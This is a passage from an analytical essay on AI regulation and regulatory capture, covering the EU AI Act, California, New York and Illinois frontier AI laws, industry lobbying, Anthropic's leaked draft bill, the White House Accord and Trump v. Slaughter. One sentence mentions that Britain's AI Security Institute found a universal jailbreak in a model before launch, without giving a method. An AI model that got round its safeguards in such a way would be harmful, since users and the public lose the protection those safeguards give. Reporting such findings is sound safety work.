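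People who resign usually give up good pay, and these two had seen more than outsiders can. But two departures are weak evidence of what thousands of other employees believe, and those who are satisfied have no reason to announce it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considers current models low-risk and has stayed, even though he puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

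On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Losing skilled people might slow those companies down. It would also remove the staff most likely to notice a problem like the one in May and insist that someone act on it. If such people refused to work for any frontier developer, the developers would have no reason to compete for them by being careful.

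## How AI laws have been written, delayed and influenced

Governments have begun to turn AI companies' promises into legal duties. Most of the resulting laws are weaker than their first drafts or will take effect later than planned. Opponents of regulation can see this as evidence that governments write bad rules, and supporters as evidence that the industry gets what it wants.

Telling the two explanations apart requires a definition of capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts an outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, it is not capture when a company talks lawmakers out of an unworkable rule, or when lawmakers weaken a good rule through their own mistake.

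### The European Union's AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which would regulate AI by use. The proposal banned a few practices, set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, and left most other uses alone. It had no separate duties for general-purpose models, which can be used for almost anything. This gap became obvious when OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later.

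The Act was still under negotiation, so lawmakers could fill the gap. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the companies that make these models. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed relying on codes of conduct instead. Two experts told Wei and colleagues that Cédric O, a former French minister who had helped found the developer Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would exempt it.

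The three large governments mostly lost, and the well-connected companies they supported did not get the exemption they wanted. Under the final law, makers of general-purpose models must document them, and makers of the most powerful models must also test for severe risks, report serious incidents and protect those models from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in the second group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

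Companies may have had more success with the details. Independent experts drafted a code of practice explaining how developers could comply with the Act, and about a thousand participants commented on it. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) complain in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that successive drafts weakened the code until its human rights protections were optional. The change is hard to defend as a correction, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. The drafters may have concluded that nobody could yet test a model for such harm, but that would also be true of some of the risks they kept.

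The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI were due to apply in August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and a Commission spokesman ruled out any delay. Four months later the Commission proposed a delay in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to *The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They moved the deadline to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

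The Commission gave two practical reasons. The technical standards explaining how to comply were late, and some countries had not yet appointed anyone to enforce the rules. It also said that simpler rules would make European companies more competitive, which the companies themselves had argued. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission adopted this argument uncritically.

Even a Commission with no sympathy for industry might have delayed rules that nobody was ready to apply. The amendments left the duties of frontier developers on schedule and banned apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, so they did not simply grant the industry's requests. However, company employees do much of the work of writing technical standards. One expert told Wei and colleagues that some companies might be slowing that work on purpose, though nobody else in the 17 interviews mentioned this.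 If the expert is right, the industry helped create the problem that justified the delay.

The Act is a clear example of the pacing problem. The Commission could not enforce the rules on frontier models until more than five years after it proposed the law. If the new date holds, the main high-risk rules will take effect more than six and a half years after the proposal, nearly as long as the average for American workplace safety rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from new technology may expose the public to capture. The AI Act suggests that delay carries the same risk, because each extra year gave companies another chance to ask for changes.

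### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law was stricter than any law a US state has enacted since. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have a way to shut these models down, pay for a yearly outside audit, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The state could have sued developers that broke these rules.

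The early versions would also have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee developers. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to Wiener asking him to remove the office and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm happened. Wiener made both changes in August, at least in part, and Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Anthropic requested the change in writing and it soon followed, which is unusually good evidence of influence. It is harder to say whether this was capture. Anthropic argued that safety practices were too immature for a new office to set them in rules, and any disinterested critic could also have objected that too little was known. But a legislature worried about ignorance could have given the office money for experts and no power to write rules. Removing the office left California without a specialist body that could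 have learned the subject.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill even after the amendments, as did some academics and members of Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports a similar complaint from critics, that the thresholds would miss small models that gained worrying abilities through more efficient training.

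Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with enormous computing power, so the earlier bill's focus on large models can't have been his decisive objection. The biggest difference was that SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and relied mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

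Newsom had also asked a group of experts for advice after the veto. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out the "trust but verify" approach behind SB 53, in which companies choose their own safety practices and disclose enough for others to check them. SB 53 therefore looks more like a considered revision than a concession to lobbyists, though lobbying may still have killed the first bill.

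Amendments to SB 53 also limited which companies it covered. According to a July 2025 California State Assembly analysis, legislators added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid burdening smaller startups. The final law raised this to $500 million. Newsom said the law "does a little, not enough", as quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

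### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the remaining differences "minor but meaningful".

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as finally agreed |
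|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Those training models that cost over $100 million | Those with over $500 million in revenue | Those that had spent over $100 million on training | Those with over $500 million in revenue |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
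| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Matching California's law lets a company write one safety plan for both states and helps officials share what they learn. There was also a respectable argument for dropping the ban, since there is no agreed way to measure an "unreasonable" risk from an AI model, although courts regularly judge reasonableness in other industries.

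The smaller fine is harder to explain as a correction. A company can follow the same procedures in two states even if the fines differ, so consistency did not require New York to cut its maximum fine by 90 percent. New York can now fine a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue at most $1 million for a first violation, or 0.01 percent of revenue. The European Union could fine the same company up to 3 percent, or $300 million. Large technology companies had lobbied against the bill, and the smaller fine helped them without obviously helping anyone else. It seems the most likely of these amendments to reflect capture, though no public document shows why Hochul wanted it.

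Illinois's SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws but requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that campaigners had failed to keep such a requirement in either of those laws. Illinois also requires large developers to let employees report concerns anonymously and to update them monthly on what happened, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A state can therefore adopt a requirement that the industry avoided elsewhere, and this is easier because legislators can copy most of the text from existing laws.

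Copying also helps states pass laws quickly. California's SB 53 took effect within a year of its introduction. But this speed was possible partly because legislators left the hardest questions to the companies. The California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose. The European Union tried to specify more and took much longer.

The strictest state bills rarely become law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that modest ones mirroring existing industry practice had become law while the most demanding had failed. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, describes the same pattern in AI bills more generally, with legislators returning with narrower proposals after governors rejected broad ones as too burdensome. This could mean that the industry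 can block strict bills, or that governors, who answer for their state's economy, share the industry's stake in speed without needing much persuasion.

### How the state laws work in practice

SB 53 gives officials information about AI risks that outsiders could only guess at under voluntary commitments. Large developers must send California's emergency services office regular summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. They must also publish the results of their risk assessments before releasing a frontier model.

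People disagree about whether anyone can check this information. Carnegie's November 2026 study (Ziosi et al.) credits California's approach with empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, objects that the law provides no systematic way to do so, leaving enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Both are partly right, because the attorney general can take a company to court, but the law doesn't provide for inspections to find out whether there are grounds to. The Carnegie study itself calls for California to build up its capacity for outside evaluation.

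In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety policy seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. A company that writes the rule it must follow can also claim to know best what the rule means. A regulator with power to approve or reject the policy could have asked for clearer wording beforehand.

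Carnegie's contributors treat many basic matters as unsettled, including how detailed safety plans must be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They also openly say that the law is meant partly to produce evidence for better laws later. That is a reasonable answer to the pacing problem if legislators revisit the law, but otherwise a temporary measure becomes permanent.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, also endorses compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That support suggests that disclosure laws answer some of the usual objections to regulation, though they cannot stop a dangerous model.

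### What studies of AI lobbying can show

The two main studies of capture in AI policy reach very different conclusions, partly because they count different things. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed experts from government, universities and civil society groups. They excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the sample probably leaned towards people who worry about industry influence.

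Most of the experts nevertheless thought American policy on these models had not been captured. They worried about future capture, which most expected to produce weak rules or none. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important way companies exert influence. For example, a company might persuade officials that the main issue is competition with China, so that a safety rule looks like a handicap before anyone has debated it.

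Direct lobbying came up in 13 interviews. According to figures collected by Wei and colleagues, industry hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. That year, 77 percent of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry. These figures fit Olson's theory that a few companies with a lot at stake will organise more easily than the public, but they don't show what the meetings achieved.

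Interviews can reveal private dealings that leave no public record, but 17 people chosen for their expertise are not a representative sample. No American frontier law existed when the interviews took place in early 2024, so the experts could describe attempts to influence policy but very few results. They also named 14 goals for AI regulation, which makes it difficult to agree on when an outcome goes against the public interest.

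Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, hiring former officials, exaggerating what AI can do and ignoring existing laws. Two researchers read each article and marked the mechanisms they saw. At first the pair agreed completely on 21 articles, partly on 44 and not at all on 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any instance they still disagreed on.

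Birhane and colleagues count any reported tactic as an "instance", whereas Wei and colleagues require that the tactic caused a bad outcome. A newspaper report that a company lobbied against a law and lost would therefore count only for Birhane and colleagues. Their list also includes behaviour that has little to do with regulators, such as breaking copyright law. A company that does this may deserve punishment, but that alone does not mean officials are serving its interests.

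Of the 100 articles, the researchers took 25 from a collection that experts had chosen for its coverage of regulation and attempts to shape the debate about it. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second, which shows how much the results depend on the selection of articles. Neither figure measures how common lobbying is, because Reuters may not report a private meeting that changes a law, while one public complaint by a famous executive may produce many stories.

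In 49 of the articles, Birhane and colleagues found arguments that they thought companies or officials were using to justify capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation. Peltzman's work on new drugs suggests that it sometimes does, and classifying the argument as a justification for capture doesn't help determine when it is true. Birhane and colleagues state that their results don't show whether the tactics changed any regulation. Their list is most useful as a guide to what investigators should look for.

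### Lobbying and election money

Spending records are more precise than news reports, though they don't prove influence either. Federal filings show that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million. Meta spent about $26 million, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light regulation, began in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

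So the industry is divided over regulation, and a legislator who supports it can find wealthy allies there. But targeting Bores could deter other legislators from sponsoring AI laws even if he won, because it showed them that they might be targeted too. Money from Anthropic may reduce this fear, but it also makes supporters of regulation depend on a company they would have to regulate.

### The campaign to override state laws

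Many developers and investors want preemption, a national law that would override state laws on the same subject. In testimony for the congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer argued that a confusing patchwork of state rules would hold back AI, and pointed out that Congress had already preempted state rules in aviation and railways. He cited Colorado, which passed a broad AI law in 2024 and then postponed it because of its cost and confusing provisions. Colorado's governor had asked Congress to override the law.

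The Colorado law is a good example of a weak draft, but the patchwork argument applies less well to frontier models. The three state frontier laws are nearly identical, and MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard that it calls "reverse federalism". The consultancy KPMG (2026) also thinks they could become a de facto national standard. A company that mainly wanted consistency could be fairly content with them.

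The first big attempt at preemption came in 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws without replacing them with national safety rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort to remove it, said the ban could let big technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to the Cato Institute. The vote was a defeat for companies with enormous lobbying budgets, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they control Congress. President Trump then pursued preemption through an executive order that December.

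Some supporters of regulation, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, would accept federal preemption of state laws, but only after Congress creates a strong federal system, and only for the specific functions that system takes over. The order matters because preemption lasts until Congress acts again. If the national rules were weak, states couldn't make improvements like the audits Illinois added when it improved on California's law.

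### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft attracted attention because Anthropic had publicly asked for tougher regulation than its rivals. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the draft allowed the government to block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or severely injuring more than 50 people.

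*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) identifies several other obstacles. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the judgement of the department or outside evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them.

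The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and stopped state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to block. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, expected self-certified auditors to compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. In New York, car testing stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars, which gives some support to his prediction.

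Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that federal policymakers had wanted to see the company's existing proposals written as a bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as saying the text left out some things the company would like in law. Cimino admitted that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported that Amodei said in December that he had not read the text and that his staff had gone beyond their task.

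The draft never became law, so it can't be a case of capture. Requiring a court order also has a reasonable motive. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious executive branch, and any company might fear officials who could block its products to punish it. Judges would protect against that abuse. But this fear does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves or why states should lose their powers.

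Wei and colleagues noted that many companies support AI regulation more warmly in public than in private. The leak offers a rare comparison, and it supports that observation even for the developer with the strongest public record. Outsiders saw the draft only because someone gave it to a journalist, so they can't tell how typical it is. The criticism also got results within days, which is an argument for publishing the texts that companies send to legislators.

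### Whether developers want rules that keep rivals out

Critics often accuse developers of asking for regulation because small competitors could not afford to comply. The logic is sound, since many compliance costs don't grow with a company's size. A hypothetical compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, but 50 percent for a startup that takes in $10 million.

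The usual reply is that SB 53's revenue threshold exempts the startup from the heaviest duties, and that a startup training only smaller models has no duties under the law. For a company at the threshold, the hypothetical $5 million would be 1 percent of revenue. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

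The companies' behaviour does not fit the accusation very well either. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, which they should have welcomed if strict rules protected large developers. Companies using AI policy against competitors came up in only three of the 17 interviews. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator, nevertheless finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep rivals out. It argues that the greater risk is that other groups, such as lawyers and teachers, might use an AI regulator to protect their jobs.

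Accusing a rule's supporters of regulatory capture can itself be a lobbying tactic. *Reverse regulatory capture* describes companies that warn of capture to defeat rules they dislike, a tactic that works best on people who already distrust big business. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some companies that make this charge. A startup investor who says a safety law would entrench the largest developers may be right, but would also profit if the law failed.

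A subtler version of the charge is more plausible. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they spend nothing extra while competitors have to catch up. SB 53 fits this description quite well, because leading developers had published safety plans before it passed. If those practices are good, the public gains when a careless rival has to adopt them, even though the leaders also benefit. The public is harmed if lawmakers never require more than the leaders already do.

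Lawmakers could also lower or remove the thresholds that protect small companies. If cheap models became dangerous, regulating them would mean regulating smaller developers. Most startups could afford to write a safety plan, but an expensive licence would give large developers the protection from competition that critics accuse them of seeking.

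## Whether governments have their own stake in speed

Stopping developers from choosing their own inspectors achieves less if the inspectors work for a government that also wants AI developed quickly. When the Atomic Energy Commission approved the Detroit reactor in 1956, US officials feared that rival countries would develop nuclear power first. US officials now describe AI as a race with China. The armed forces also use AI, and economic growth has come to depend on corporate investment in it.

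### The race with China

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI strategy "Winning the Race" (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). It presented winning as essential to national security and the economy, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. President Trump wrote in the strategy that breakthroughs in technologies such as AI could "reshape the global balance of power".

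In the strategy, the administration told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, to ensure that investigations begun under the previous president did not unduly burden AI innovation. That December the FTC cited the strategy when it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had opposed the order in 2024, so he might have cancelled it anyway.

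An official who wants to win an AI race with China may still be serving the public. If China would be less careful, an American lead could make the world safer, and the United States could use part of that lead for testing. But Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States, and if both governments are persuaded, neither slows down.

An international agreement could get both countries out of this trap, but the United States has moved away from one. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, recalled in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that Vice President Vance had tried a year earlier to shift the discussion "from safety to opportunity". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among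 the themes of his speech.

A government can make the same mistake as a company even if it cares about all its citizens. Suppose the two firms in the earlier example are in different countries, one of them the US. Each firm gains 38 by going fast and adds an expected 200 of harm to the world's public. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so if the harm fell evenly on everyone, their share would be 8. A US government that counted only American gains and losses would let its firm race. If all the harm fell on Americans, the same government would stop the firm. By this reasoning, national governments protect people better against local disasters, such as a cyberattack on a city's hospitals, than against global ones, such as an engineered pandemic.

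### Military use and investment

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says this made the US military "the premier AI-enabled fighting force". A military customer wants the newest models before its enemies have them, but it also has good reason to want models that don't fail or leak secrets.

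That interest has already led the government to oppose a safeguard. Anthropic barred the military from using its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and refused to drop those limits under pressure. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) notes that an administration committed to deregulation was willing to regulate Anthropic. The administration's defenders could reply that elected officials should decide how the military uses its tools. Even so, an AI regulator under the same president might have struggled to side with the company.

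The administration also claims credit for private investment in AI infrastructure. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software, about 4 percent of the US economy, accounted for 92 percent of its growth in the first half of 2025. Not all of that spending was on AI, and Furman said other parts of the economy would probably have grown faster without the boom. Voters could still punish a president at the next election for approving a rule that frightened investors.

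### Federal action in 2026

The June 2 order, which lets developers volunteer models for government testing before release, focuses on cyberattacks. It directs the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The agency protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it may see a model that is good at hacking as both a danger and a useful tool. This conflict of interest is similar to the older dual mandates.

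Even voluntary testing met resistance inside the administration. Before Trump called off the first signing of the order in May, his adviser David Sacks reportedly warned him that voluntary review could become compulsory. Amodei wanted the order to include compulsory testing and the power to block releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. The administration's refusal of that power may suggest that leading developers didn't control it, since one of them had offered the power. But the refusal doesn't show that the government was acting only on its own interests, because many other companies and investors wanted lighter rules.

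Outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are, because the government has kept their framework confidential. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition of advocates urged Trump to release the framework.

The administration did slow some releases. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that fears about cyberattacks led officials to restrict or delay access twice in the summer of 2026, first to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Gadinis, Anthropic widened access to its most capable model in July only after the federal government had approved. Officials still publicly rejected "an FDA for AI" but privately admitted that they could not leave the industry entirely alone.

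These interventions are the best evidence that a government in a race will sometimes hold back its own companies. They are weaker evidence that it will do so fairly, because no published standard set out what the companies had to prove, and one of the companies was already in a dispute with the administration. Officials without a set standard can favour a friendly company or punish a hostile one, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish either from a real judgement about safety.

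In September, Trump rejected the idea of a standing regulator. He posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Gadinis quotes him. A president who decides case by case can act quickly in an emergency. But he has the strongest political interest in an AI boom, and no one person can examine every frontier model.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Accord is therefore not limited to machines that surpass humans.

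*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It should also hire an outside auditor or evaluator for an independent assessment. Finally, an independent committee of its board should receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

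Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the agreement the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, as Londono does. Duball describes the same six companies agreeing to the same four points after the same meeting, so the two names almost certainly refer to one set of promises.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no means of enforcement. He told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. This argument uses the common objection that regulators know too little to justify letting companies police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the Accord only "a start". The Accord's text allows for later laws.

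The original promises had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, said each company "will aim to" hold a meeting of its board committee by the same date.

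Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also hire the auditors themselves, as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial there. Hiring an auditor in December could therefore satisfy the Accord, even if the auditor has not found anything out.

The White House task force that agreed these dates adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence. Its three vice chairs are Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official; Scott Kupor, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that helped fund the campaign against strict AI laws; and Andrew Ferguson, who led the FTC when it cancelled the Rytr order. Between them, the four have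 ties to national security, AI investment and deregulation, though they may all take safety seriously.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress could try to protect an AI regulator from these pressures by limiting the president's power to dismiss its leaders. For decades the law let a president remove the FTC's five commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats without giving a cause, according to the ABA Journal. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, challenged her dismissal, and a district court and an appeals court sided with her because of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court had upheld the same limit.

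On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter and overruled the 1935 decision (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president and that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power" (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). He concluded that the president must control the FTC, and so must be able to dismiss its officials. Only then, he wrote, are officials "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (Democracy Docket, *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*).

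A federal AI regulator that could license models, order recalls or fine developers would almost certainly exercise executive power too. Congress could give its leaders fixed terms, but the president could still dismiss them at any time. Even without a dismissal, a regulator who knows that the president wants a model released might approve it to keep their job.

Gadinis argues that the main proposals in Washington all have this weakness. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause AI development until a new cabinet department exists, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, wants an office that can block releases. The Treasury wants an industry-funded body that reports to one of its officials. Under each proposal, the president could dismiss the federal official in charge.

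The ruling may allow some bodies to remain independent. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Roberts acknowledged that some offices created by Congress have no executive power, but his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve. A body that only tested models and published the results might also count as having no executive power, because it would give no orders, but no court has settled that question for an AI body.

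The decision also concerns only federal agencies, so it does not let the president dismiss California's or New York's regulators. A president who dismisses a federal regulator still cannot repeal the law that the regulator enforces. If Congress required developers to pass a particular test before releasing a model, a more obedient replacement would still have to apply it. A law that let the replacement decide what counted as safe would give much less protection.

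Roberts's point about accountability is a serious objection to independent regulators. If an industry captured an agency whose leaders nobody could dismiss, voters could not remove those leaders by electing a new president. Presidential control gives voters that remedy, but it also lets the president's stake in speed influence the regulator.

### Countries with few frontier developers

A country without a frontier developer has no lead to protect, so it loses less from a delay of a few months. It still hopes to gain from AI. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, a US-led agreement on technology supply chains, calls AI "a transformative force for our long-term prosperity". *The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026) links AI to competitiveness and economic growth. Governments may sign such texts partly to please the United States, and none of this language obliges them to release models sooner.

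International summits have also moved towards the American position. The declaration from the first summit, in Britain in 2023, was mainly about safety. MeriTalk reports that the declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi stressed "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation.

Governments with less of a stake often have less power too. According to Gadinis, Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a universal jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards that works on almost any request) and published the result. But the institute had no power to stop the launch. A small country could ban a model, but the company might leave that market, and the ban would not protect the country from people using the model elsewhere.

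The European Union has far more leverage, because it can fine developers or restrict their models, and developers want access to its roughly 450 million people. It also has fewer leading developers to protect than the United States. But it still has a stake in speed. France, Germany and Italy tried to soften the AI Act, and the Commission later gave competitiveness as a reason for delaying some of the Act's rules.

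In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. It surveyed more than 28,000 adults outside the United States. In the median country, 53 percent trusted the European Union, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. The answers may reflect people's general opinion of each government more than any knowledge of its AI rules.

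### What could make a government cautious

Governments also have reasons for caution that companies lack. If a developer goes bankrupt, it stops paying for the harm it caused, and the government still has to treat the injured and repair the damage. The two interventions in the summer of 2026 fit this explanation, since officials acted on the danger of cyberattacks, which could quickly reach American networks. Tabarrok's worry about short-sighted politicians applies more to slower harms.

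China's rules suggest that a government in a race will accept some delay to its own companies when it fears something else more than falling behind. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public an AI service that could influence opinion. These rules serve censorship more than protection from catastrophe.

Courts can restrain an executive that abuses its power over developers. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic, though an appeals court in Washington later declined to suspend a related measure. On the day it decided Slaughter's case, the Supreme Court also ruled that the administration had wrongly dismissed a Federal Reserve official without letting her argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).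 Courts are less useful when the executive does too little, because a judge usually can't order an agency to test a model unless a law requires it.

Congress could pass such a law, and the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 showed that it could resist the campaign against state rules. But Duball describes Congress as at an impasse, with Trump opposed to federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force. The pacing problem can therefore weaken the legislature's check on the executive as well as an agency's check on companies.

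### What voters want

American voters favour caution when asked directly. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 US adults in April and May 2025, 80 percent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on keeping the United States ahead of its rivals, so a sponsor's bias towards caution is unlikely to explain the result.

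In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 US adults whether they were more worried that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent said not far enough and 21 percent said too far. Pew also surveyed 1,013 AI experts that year, and 56 percent said not far enough.

The same people doubted that either the government or companies would do their jobs well. In the Pew survey, 62 percent of the public had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use it responsibly. Many Americans therefore want more regulation from a government they don't expect to regulate well. In the Gallup survey, 72 percent thought independent experts should carry out safety tests, which is consistent with wanting testers from outside both government and industry.

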